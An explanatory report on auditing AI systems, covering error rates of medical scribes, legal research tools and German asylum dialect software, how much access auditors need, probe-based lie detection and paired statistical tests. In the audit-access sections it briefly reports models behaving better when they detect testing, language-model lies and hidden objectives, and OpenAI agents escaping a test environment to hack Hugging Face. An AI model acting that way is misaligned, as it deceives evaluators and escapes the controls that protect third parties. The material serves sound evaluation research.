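Clinicians have taken up scribes quickly. The C.D. Howe Institute summary describes a national programme of funded licences that has supported more than 11.5 million patient encounters, at about 1.2 million a month. Its organisers included live demonstrations in their vendor testing. In an independent evaluation of the programme, about 90% of clinicians called the tool valuable and about 80% reported a significantly lower mental load. Those figures measure satisfaction, and a clinician who overlooks a wrong drug in a note may rate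 the scribe just as highly. If 1% of notes contained a wrong drug, about 12,000 notes a month would be affected.

### A test of scribes from August 2026

A study that avoids some of the weaknesses of the Ontario test found that newer scribes still make serious errors. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes, most in August 2026. They played audio to two of the products and sent transcripts to the third through its programming interface. The team wrote 40 of the consultations and took the rest from British and American research collections. Most of the British ones paired real clinicians with actors.

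AI models did most of the checking. One model went through every note 12 times, 11 times looking for a particular kind of failure, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of these as important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements, leaving 618 possible errors.

At least one surviving error appeared in 177 notes (31.3%; 95% confidence interval, 27.0% to 35.6%). The rates for the three products were 21%, 40% and 42%, but the researchers warn against ranking them because the products did not all receive the consultations in the same form. One scribe replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Another recorded a definite aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. That error could lead a doctor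 to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

Part of the error rate depends on the test set-up, because none of the scribes had a patient record and some invented names, sexes and dates that a record might have supplied. The rate falls to 24.8% when these errors are excluded.

A doctor on the research team confirmed 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an outside clinician confirmed 12 of 12. But the researchers had mixed in 13 candidate errors that the models had rejected, and the two clinicians judged all of those to be real too. Either the models were too strict, in which case 31.3% is an undercount, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone flags. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot distinguish between these explanations.

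In the same study, the result depended heavily on the marking instructions. On a sample of the notes, models given the strict instruction confirmed 9.3% of the candidate errors, and the same models given a lenient one confirmed 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a confirmed error, depending on the standard. If one vendor reports an error rate of 5% and another reports 20%, a hospital therefore can't tell which scribe is better unless the same people or models marked both under the same instructions.

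The team released all 618 findings with the supporting transcript passages, every prompt and the code, so others can repeat the audit on different products. It did not name the scribes, and the products' terms of use prevented it from reproducing their notes at length. None of the products provided a version number. The lead author is affiliated with Composo, an AI evaluation company that may have an interest in showing that AI output needs checking, but none of the products tested was the team's own.

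### Invented speech in Whisper transcripts

A speech recogniser can also fill a gap in the audio with invented words. In *Careless Whisper*, a 2024 paper, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's recogniser Whisper on recordings from AphasiaBank, the archive that Mei and colleagues also used. About 1% of the transcriptions contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence or claimed a false authority.

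That 1% applies to short segments of speech, and a consultation contains many. If a consultation had 20 segments and each independently had a 1% chance of containing invented text, the chance of at least one invention would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. In practice, inventions are unlikely to be spread so evenly. In tests Mei and colleagues ran in October 2023, nearly all the inventions occurred in the speech of people with aphasia.

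Both sets of figures describe software from 2023, and OpenAI has released newer recognisers since, so the 1% rate may not apply to current products. The invented aspirin allergy shows that medical software still fabricates content, although that error may have come from the model that wrote the note rather than the speech recogniser.

### Legal research tools

Legal research tools answer a lawyer's question in ordinary language and cite supporting cases. They rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and a language model writes an answer based on them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content from Westlaw, which it owns.

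Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims with 202 questions. They preregistered the questions so that they could not choose the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice, and 70 depended on place or date. Thirty asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to its main tool, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The first version of the study therefore covered only Lexis+ AI, a smaller Thomson Reuters product called Ask Practical Law AI, and the general-purpose model GPT-4. The company granted access after the researchers released those results, and they tested the Westlaw tool on the same questions in late May 2024.

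The audit team counted an answer as hallucinated if it stated something false or cited a source that did not support it. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined to respond, missed the question or gave no sources. Team members with legal training graded every response by hand. Another grader marked 48 of the responses without seeing the first grades, and the two sets of grades matched 85% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77.

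| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI also answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and their answers were not significantly more trustworthy. Ask Practical Law AI looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI in the last column mainly because it so often failed to give a full answer. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw's tool.

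Many of the errors would be hard to spot without reading the cited case. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of the court's actual holding for several decisions. It also stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which a state court cannot do. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping as current law and cited the case in which the state's highest court had struck it down. The citation was "hallucination-free" by LexisNexis's narrow definition because the link led to a real case.

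LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) recounts that both companies disputed the findings. Thomson Reuters said that its internal tests showed a lower rate, but did not publish them. One reasonable criticism is that the questions were harder than those lawyers ask every day. Magesh and colleagues accept that their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in ordinary use, and point out that only the vendors know what lawyers ask. Even if the questions were unusually hard, a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that the tools avoid hallucinations, though the difficulty matters much more to a law firm estimating how many answers it will have to correct.

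The researchers released the questions, outputs and labels for a random half of the dataset and withheld the rest so that vendors could not train on it. Outsiders can therefore recompute the results for about 100 questions per tool and dispute individual grades.

Newer evidence is not reassuring, although it concerns different features of the products. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for comparing laws across all 50 US states. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while starting a business. The answer key came from a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor.

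| Tool | Correct answers | Share of its "yes" answers that were right | Share of true "yes" cases it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA, a research tool | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, with a corrected answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The two commercial tools would mislead a lawyer in different ways. Half of the laws Westlaw reported were not in the answer key, and Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the laws that were in it.

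The comparison with STARA is less fair than it looks. Some of the researchers had helped build STARA. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters of input, so the researchers had to cut most of the context from its questions. The government lawyers had also missed some laws, including programmes in five states, and the researchers corrected the answer key only where it disagreed with STARA. Some of Westlaw's apparent errors may therefore also be correct answers. STARA's uncorrected 83% is the figure to compare with 58% and 64%.

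Court cases provide evidence from real use. LLRX describes *United States v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court in April 2026 criticised a lawyer whose brief, prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions that in October 2026 another court reviewed filings by someone who admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. It also cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.

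Such a list cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings prepared with AI were correct. Afane and colleagues note that most reported incidents involve consumer chatbots, not the specialised tools. The growing number of cases may also reflect wider use or closer checking by judges. However, *Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

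### Germany's dialect recognition software

Since 2017, Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used software called DIAS to help check where asylum applicants come from. Juliane Beck describes the process in Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026). An applicant over 14 who has no identity papers, or whose papers look suspect, describes a picture over the phone for two or three minutes in their mother tongue. The software compares the recording with statistical models of five Arabic dialects, Dari and Persian, then reports probabilities, for example 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. If the result does not fit the stated origin, the interviewer can question the applicant more closely at the hearing.

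BAMF claims a recognition rate of up to 85%, so the rate may be lower for some dialects or recordings. An applicant's lawyer can't tell from this figure alone how BAMF measured it or on whose speech. The university TH Nürnberg evaluated the software in 2024, but when Beck wrote in June 2026, the promised white paper had not appeared and had no publication date. Beck also reports that BAMF gave short and evasive answers to a freedom of information request that asked detailed questions about the software.

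Even if the 85% figure holds for everyone, the software could wrongly contradict many truthful people. If 50 of 1,000 applicants misstate their origin, and the software wrongly contradicts 15% of the 950 who tell the truth, it wrongly contradicts about 142 people. If it also catches all 50 false statements, it produces about 192 contradictions, of which 74% are wrong. That proportion is higher if it misses some of the false statements.

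In general, if *m* is the share of applicants who misstate their origin and *e* is the share of truthful applicants whom the software contradicts, the smallest possible share of wrong contradictions is

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + m]

BAMF uses DIAS mainly where it already has doubts, so *m* could be well above 5%. The result depends heavily on it.

| Assumed share who misstate their origin | Truthful people contradicted, per 1,000 applicants | Minimum share of contradictions that are wrong |
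|---|---|---|
| 5% | 142 | 74% |
| 20% | 120 | 38% |
| 50% | 75 | 13% |

The calculation treats every recognition error as a contradiction, which overstates the problem where the wrongly chosen dialect is also spoken in the applicant's country. But the error rate is probably higher for some groups. Beck points to people from border regions, speakers of minority dialects, and people whose speech has changed during years in other countries. An average over clear examples of each dialect would not show these higher rates.

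Some linguists doubt that dialect recognition is possible for certain languages. AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software* quotes the computational linguist Mark Liberman, who calls the attempt to draw sharp lines between spoken Iranian Persian, Dari and Pashto "probably pretty much hopeless". Liberman directs the consortium that supplied most of the software's training data, though he added that he is no expert on Persian languages. BAMF extended the software to these languages in July 2022 and stopped using it for Pashto in April 2023.

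BAMF replies that DIAS only assists its staff, who weigh many sources before they decide. But BAMF could not explain how much the software's result counts in a decision, and according to Beck its staff lack proper training in how the software works and where it fails. Applicants may dispute the result at their hearing, but they cannot examine how the software reached it. Publishing the Nürnberg evaluation would not settle individual cases, but lawyers could use error rates for each dialect to challenge a result.

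### What the cases have in common

The organisations responsible for these systems tend to rely on a person to catch errors, but none of the tests above measured how many that person catches. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes and clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%. The automated reviewer may have been too strict, or the clinicians may have missed most of the errors. Auditors could find out which by planting known errors in notes and counting how many the clinicians correct before signing.

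Reviewers also differ in what they can check a system's output against. A lawyer can open the cited case, and a doctor can usually remember the consultation if they read the note soon enough. An asylum official often has no independent record of where the applicant grew up, which is why the software is used. Human review is therefore a much weaker safeguard in asylum work than in law.

Whether mistakes are found also depends on whether anyone has a reason to look for them. In court, the opposing side gains from finding a false citation, and the judge may check too, which probably helps explain why legal errors are so well documented. No opponent reads a patient's medical record in search of a wrong drug, and an asylum applicant who suspects a mistake cannot rerun the software.

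Vendors and agencies often hold better evidence than their outside critics. Thomson Reuters has its internal test results, and Supply Ontario had the notes from all 20 scribes. BAMF could publish error rates for each dialect if it has them. Some of this material may be confidential for good reason. But a vendor that dismisses an audit because its product has since improved could run the same test on the new version and publish the answers, as long as the test items had not leaked into its training data.

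## How much access does an auditor need?

An auditor can usually measure how often a language system makes mistakes from its outputs alone, given enough of them from realistic use. The auditor often needs deeper access to find out why the mistakes happen, or whether the vendor has passed off something else as the system's real output. Companies resist giving that access because it can expose trade secrets and personal data, so it helps to know which questions require it.

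### What an auditor sees at each level

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access to a system from outside-the-box access, which covers material about how the developer built, tested and deployed it. These categories apply to an AI scribe roughly as follows.

| Access | What the auditor can see | What it helps to establish |
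|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The notes that the scribe writes for recordings the auditor submits | How often the notes are wrong |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as word probabilities | Whether the scribe was unsure where it went wrong |
| White-box | The model's weights and activations, with the ability to retrain it | How the model produces an error, and which unusual inputs might cause others |
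| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation and the vendor's own test results | Whether the test recordings were in the training data, and whether the vendor knew about a fault |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input.

Word probabilities are easier to interpret. Suppose a doctor says "Celexa", an antidepressant, and the speech recogniser writes "Celebrex", a painkiller. An auditor can see from the note alone that the drug is wrong. If the recogniser gave Celebrex a probability of 51% and Celexa 47%, the vendor could have made it flag the word to the doctor as uncertain. If it gave Celebrex 99%, a warning based on probabilities would not have caught the error.

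An auditor who can see a system's probabilities can also check its calibration, or whether answers given with 85% confidence are right about 85% of the time. This would be a useful test of the German asylum software DIAS, because an official can reasonably treat a result of "85% Gulf Arabic" as strong evidence only if such results are usually correct.

Black-box access also makes it hard to study the parts of a system separately, as Casper and colleagues point out. For example, an auditor who can read a scribe's intermediate transcript can see whether "plant care" replaced "pantoprazole" before the text generator wrote the note. Reading the transcript doesn't require access to weights or activations, and for a product with several components, such intermediate outputs may be the most useful internal information a vendor can provide.

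An auditor can have outside-the-box access without access to the model. The Auditor General of Ontario's staff, for example, learned from purchasing files how little accuracy had counted in the choice of AI scribes, which they could not have learned by testing the scribes on recordings.

### The argument that outputs are not enough

Outside audits of the leading proprietary models relied mainly on black-box access when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper. They object to this mainly because a language system accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. Auditors therefore find only the failures triggered by the inputs they think to try, and they cannot guarantee that no others remain. A developer who knows the test can also correct the answers to the test items without fixing the underlying fault.

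With white-box access, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently. The auditor calculates gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output, and uses them to move towards an input that makes the system fail. This is harder with text than with images, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, but argue that white-box methods find different failures, including some triggered by text that looks like gibberish.

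Access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues describe a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who sees only the outputs can try many conversations and report no sign of the problem. An auditor who also sees the activations can test whether any classifier can tell from them if the user is conservative or liberal. If none can, that is stronger evidence, because the model could hardly adapt to something it does not represent. But the strength of this evidence depends on how good the classifiers are, and the paper describes such methods as imperfect.

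Asking a system to explain its answers is no substitute for further access. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that the reasons language models give tend not to match how they reached their answers. If a screening tool's explanation for rejecting an applicant is lack of experience, an auditor should not take that as the real reason.

An auditor can use training records to decide what to test. If a speech recogniser's training data contains almost no speakers from one region, the auditor can recruit more of them for the test. The auditor can also use findings from the vendor's internal tests to concentrate on what the vendor did not test.

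The objection about untested inputs matters most when somebody is trying to cause a failure. A job applicant might hide text in a CV to manipulate a screening tool, and would look for the unusual inputs that a random sample misses. A patient describing chest pain isn't trying to make the scribe fail. When errors are accidental, an auditor can use a large random sample of consultations to put an upper limit on how common they are, even without knowing what triggers them.

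Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a newer reason for white-box access. Some models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested, so good outputs are weaker evidence than they used to be. This is a serious problem for audits of general-purpose models that might deceive their evaluators. It matters much less for a dialect classifier, although a vendor could still give an auditor's account special treatment. The auditor can guard against that cheaply by buying the product anonymously.

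### Trading access for queries and computing power

An auditor who cannot get more access might be able to compensate with more test queries or more computing power. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much these can make up for limited access. It simulates the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns to carry out one audit task from the information it gets about the system.

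They trained probes with many combinations of access, number of queries and probe size, tested them on unseen examples, and identified which combinations performed equally well. If a probe with many queries and little access matches one with few queries and deep access, an auditor can trade queries for access, or access for queries. "Compute" in this experiment means the number of adjustable parameters in the probe, not the computation needed to run the audited system.

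| | Fairness gaps | Swapped responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe must do | Estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups | Detect a response that belongs to a different input | Detect a lie in a language model's reply |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each model |
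| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

The researchers gave probes increasing access to the model, starting at the output and moving inwards. Probes with the least access got only the answer. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer, and further levels added the model's hidden layers, the successive stages of computation between input and output.

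For fairness gaps, the quantity to estimate was

Δ = |E[f(x) | a = 1] − E[f(x) | a = 0]|

where f(x) is the classifier's prediction for input x, a marks the group, and E is the average. If a screening tool gives native speakers an average score of 0.60 and other applicants 0.45, the gap is 0.15. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, but more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is a difference between averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information.

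They scored the other two tasks by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For lies, this is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.50 and perfect separation scores 1. Suppose two lies get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest replies get 0.6 and 0.2. The lie has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

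In the swapped-response task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The swaps were hard to spot because the other input was similar and the classifier gave it the opposite answer with about the same confidence. Probes given only the answers stayed at about 0.50, however many queries or parameters they had. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

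Those gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so many swaps went undetected even with full access, although the best probes did better. In this experiment, the internals came from the substituted input, so the probe could use any mismatch between them and the query. A developer who faked the internals more carefully might be harder to catch.

For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and dishonest replies. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

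| AUROC for lie detection | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer did slightly better than a probe with 30 times as many transcripts and no hidden layers. Deeper layers added 0.01 or less each on average, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The benefit of full access also varied between models. Probes given only the text of the reply scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, and full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma. A rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access for another.

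The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, such as a model denying that it knows something. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind they were trained on to 0.67 on the others. More transcripts often made performance on the other kinds slightly worse, and for some of them more access did too. The researchers suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect the effects of an instruction to lie.

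A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can still raise many false alarms. It might catch 90% of lies while flagging 5% of honest replies. If 10 of 1,000 replies are lies, it would catch nine of them and flag about 50 honest ones, so roughly 85% of its warnings would be wrong.

The experiment has other limits. Two of the three tasks used synthetic data and tiny classifiers with five inputs each, so their figures do not transfer directly to speech recognisers or translation systems. Training the probes for those tasks also required over 1,000 other models for which the right answer was already known, and a real auditor would rarely have those. The trade-off plots show the best of 64 runs, chosen by its score on the test data. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, the best of 64 would typically be about 0.02 above the average, so small differences in the plots mean little. On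 the other hand, a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources.

The results qualify the case for white-box access more than they refute it. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. The fairness results support it only for properties that depend solely on the outputs, and the swapped responses are a clear counterexample to the general claim.

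### What an ordinary error-rate audit needs

The error rate of a scribe or translation system, like the fairness gap, is an average over outputs. If an auditor finds 15 wrong drugs in 500 notes, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 1.8–4.9%. Finding 60 in 2,000 notes narrows it to about 2.3–3.8%. Access to the model's activations for the first 500 notes would not normally narrow the interval, because someone still has to compare each note with what the doctor said.

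Measuring error rates requires correct answers, unlike measuring the fairness gap in that experiment. An auditor can compare the average scores of two groups of applicants without knowing who deserved the job, but cannot count transcription errors without a correct transcript. For language systems, the main shortage may therefore be expert time to prepare those answers.

More queries help only if they resemble real use. Goyal and colleagues drew their queries from the same distribution they used to measure the true gap, so their sample was representative. Magesh and colleagues, who tested the legal research tools, could not do this because only the vendors knew what lawyers actually ask. Ten times as many bar exam questions would have made their estimates more precise, but no more representative of real use. A random sample of lawyers' real queries would have helped a great deal. Such a sample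 is outside-the-box material, and a vendor could supply it without revealing anything about the model, though it would have to protect its customers' confidential information.

Being able to submit longer inputs, send many queries at once and see the version number would probably have helped auditors of legal tools and AI scribes more than access to the models' weights.

The swapped-response result applies most directly to tests that the vendor runs, as in Ontario. Internal data might have helped to show that the scribes had really written the sample notes, but the agency could more simply have played the recordings to the scribes itself. A vendor has much less opportunity to substitute anything when the auditor controls the product and the inputs.

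A lie detector would be little help with the errors described earlier. When a legal tool cites a case that a higher court has overturned, it may have failed to find the later decision. Goyal and colleagues did not count mistakes of that kind as lies in the examples they used to train their lie detectors. An auditor would still have to look up the case to find out whether it is good law.

### AI Assurance Levels

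Companies and auditors have no common standard for how much access is enough. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

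Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models. The levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify and how much it relies on the company's own statements.

| Level | What distinguishes it | Recommendation in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, which relies heavily on information from the company and mainly concerns a particular system | A starting point for frontier AI generally |
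| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader assessment of risks across the company | The next target for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and wider coverage than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |

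An auditor needs more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. The auditor may need to examine model internals, training processes, governance records and records of how the company uses its computing power, and to interview staff. The company may limit some of this access to part of the audit team, on its premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

The scale is useful because it distinguishes between an auditor who may need more access to answer a harder question and one who may need it to answer the same question without trusting the company. Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for companies such as OpenAI, not for small scribe vendors. A hospital would rarely need an audit that could rule out an elaborate fraud, but it should still ask which findings depend on the vendor's honesty.

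### Deep access with a narrow scope

Some frontier companies have begun to give evaluators much deeper access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so outsiders who see the confidential material should report their evidence and conclusions.

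Evaluators who work inside a company can examine more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers all its uses. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes a similar case. It recommends continuous assessments that cover at least the monitoring of internal AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), the agents' security controls and permissions, and whether models behave as intended. These are sensible priorities for a frontier developer, but assessing them would not show whether a hospital's AI scribe gets drug names right.

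The agreed scope can limit an investigation even when it takes place inside a company, as an inquiry into OpenAI shows. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and addressed seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

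The outside researchers' inquiry covered only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The researchers published 91 pages, so the inquiry was not superficial. But OpenAI's own report gave the full account of what happened before the attack and in the days after it, so readers had to rely mainly on the company under investigation for anything outside that week, including earlier decisions that might have made the incident possible.

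Letting evaluators in does not by itself produce useful findings, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to judge findings by asking what exactly someone is claiming, what the evaluators actually tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions whose results people often use to support inflated claims about AI's reasoning abilities.

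An auditor with extensive access can still fail to test a vendor's claim. Suppose a vendor claims that its AI scribe is accurate in emergency departments, and gives an auditor the weights, the training data and a desk in its office. If the auditor tests the scribe only on scripted conversations in a quiet room, the claim remains untested. An auditor with less access, but with 500 recordings from real emergency departments and correct notes to compare with the scribe's, would have better evidence.

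## What must be published so that others can check a result?

People checking an audit need different things depending on whether they want to recompute the score, rerun the test or repeat the audit with new data.

| Artefact | Needed to recompute the score? | Needed to rerun the test? | Needed to repeat the audit with new data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights or a frozen version | No | Yes | Only to test the same version |
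| Test items, such as recordings | Only to dispute a correct answer | Yes | No, but a description of how the auditor chose them is |
| Correct answers, or experts' labels | Yes | Yes | No, the new items need new ones |
| Annotation guide | Only to dispute a label | Yes, if people or a model judge mark the output | Yes |
| Prompts and settings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scoring code | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a comparable score |
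| Item-level results | Yes | No, but they show which outputs changed | No, but they help to explain a different result |
| Evaluation error log | Not enough by itself | No, but it shows whether the same errors recur | No, but it suggests what to look for |

Recomputing a result requires no access to the model. A patients' group with the released files could do it on a laptop, without the vendor's permission and long after the vendor has replaced the product. Bronder's experiment with a language model playing a text adventure is a small example of such a release, in which anyone can recalculate every table in the paper from the published logs. A list gives each log's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, so readers can tell whether a log has changed since the list was made.

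The same logs show why a release should include raw outputs as well as scores. In one game the model wrote "But I do not halt yet", and the software recorded the model as having stopped and declared its quest complete. Bronder reviewed 256 recorded endings and found 11 that were not clearly the model's own decision. Without those 11, one of the three narrating styles compared fell from joint first to last in its rate of definite verdicts.

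Scoring code can greatly affect a result. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the program that picks the final answer out of a model's text. The model's score on a set of maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, although its text stayed the same. A reader with the model's outputs and the scoring code could catch such a fault without running the model.

The annotation guide defines what counts as an error. The August 2026 test of AI scribes showed that an auditor who repeats a test without the original guide may get a very different error rate, even if the notes are equally good.

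An evaluation error log lets others check less than the full item-level results would. A checker can dispute the errors listed in the log but cannot find those the auditor missed, such as a wrong drug in a note that the log leaves out. If the vendor paid for the audit, a sceptical reader would most want to look for these missed errors.

### Why an average hides errors

Suppose a vendor updates an AI scribe and tests the old and new versions on the same 1,000 recordings. Each version lists the drugs correctly in 900 notes, so the vendor reports 90% accuracy for both. But the new version fixes 60 notes that the old one got wrong and introduces errors in 60 others.

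| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The vendor's two percentages come from the totals alone, so they are compatible with anything from no changed notes to 200. Only item-level results show that the number is 120, or 12%. This matters to a clinic whose doctors have learned which drug names the old version got wrong, because the 60 new errors will be in places where they don't expect them. The new errors could also be more dangerous than the old ones, or affect mainly patients with a particular accent.

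Statisticians compare two systems on the same items with a paired test, usually McNemar's. It ignores the 840 notes that both versions got right and the 40 that both got wrong, since these can't show which version is better. If the versions are equally good, each changed note is as likely to have got worse as better. On that assumption, the test calculates the probability, *p*, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. A 60–60 split is as even as possible, so *p* is 1 and there is no evidence that either version is better.

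If 50 notes had got worse and 30 had got better, the new version would have scored 88%. Eighty coin tosses split at least that unevenly only about 3% of the time, so the decline would probably be real. Someone who knew only the two scores would have to treat them as if they came from separate sets of recordings. This would give a *p* of about 0.15, and the vendor could dismiss the decline as noise.

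A high *p* doesn't show that two versions are equivalent, because a small test will often miss a real difference. A vendor that claims equivalence should state in advance the largest difference it considers negligible, called the margin. It should then show that the plausible range for the true difference lies inside that margin. Singh recommends a pair of one-sided tests for this, which amounts to checking whether a 90% confidence interval fits within the margin. In the 60–60 example, the interval extends on each side of zero by

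1.645 × √(d / n) = 1.645 × √(0.12 / 1,000) ≈ 0.018

where d is the share of notes that changed and n is the number of notes. The interval is 1.8 points either way, so the two versions are equivalent within a margin of 2 points. That conclusion concerns only their average accuracy, and it holds even though about one note in eight changed.

The vendor in this example was lucky that the two scores matched exactly. To plan a test with margin m, Singh uses the formula

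n = (1.645 + 0.842)² d / m²

With d at 12% and m at 2 points, the formula gives 1,855 items. If the versions are equally accurate, testing that many gives about a 60% chance of passing, rather than the intended 80%, because the observed difference can be too large in either direction. An 80% chance takes about 2,570 items. Item-level results still greatly reduce the testing needed. For a typical comparison in Singh's data, treating the two runs as separate samples raises the formula's figure from 1,855 items to 7,722.

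These formulas apply to items scored only as right or wrong. For a speech recogniser, an auditor can instead calculate the change in the number of errors on each recording and use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty. This also requires results for every recording from both versions.

### The audit of compressed models

Developers seldom release the data needed for a paired comparison. Singh examined claims that compressed language models were as good as the originals. Compression stores a model's weights with less precision, so the model uses less memory and can run on cheaper hardware. The usual evidence for such claims is that the two models' average accuracy differs by only a fraction of a point.

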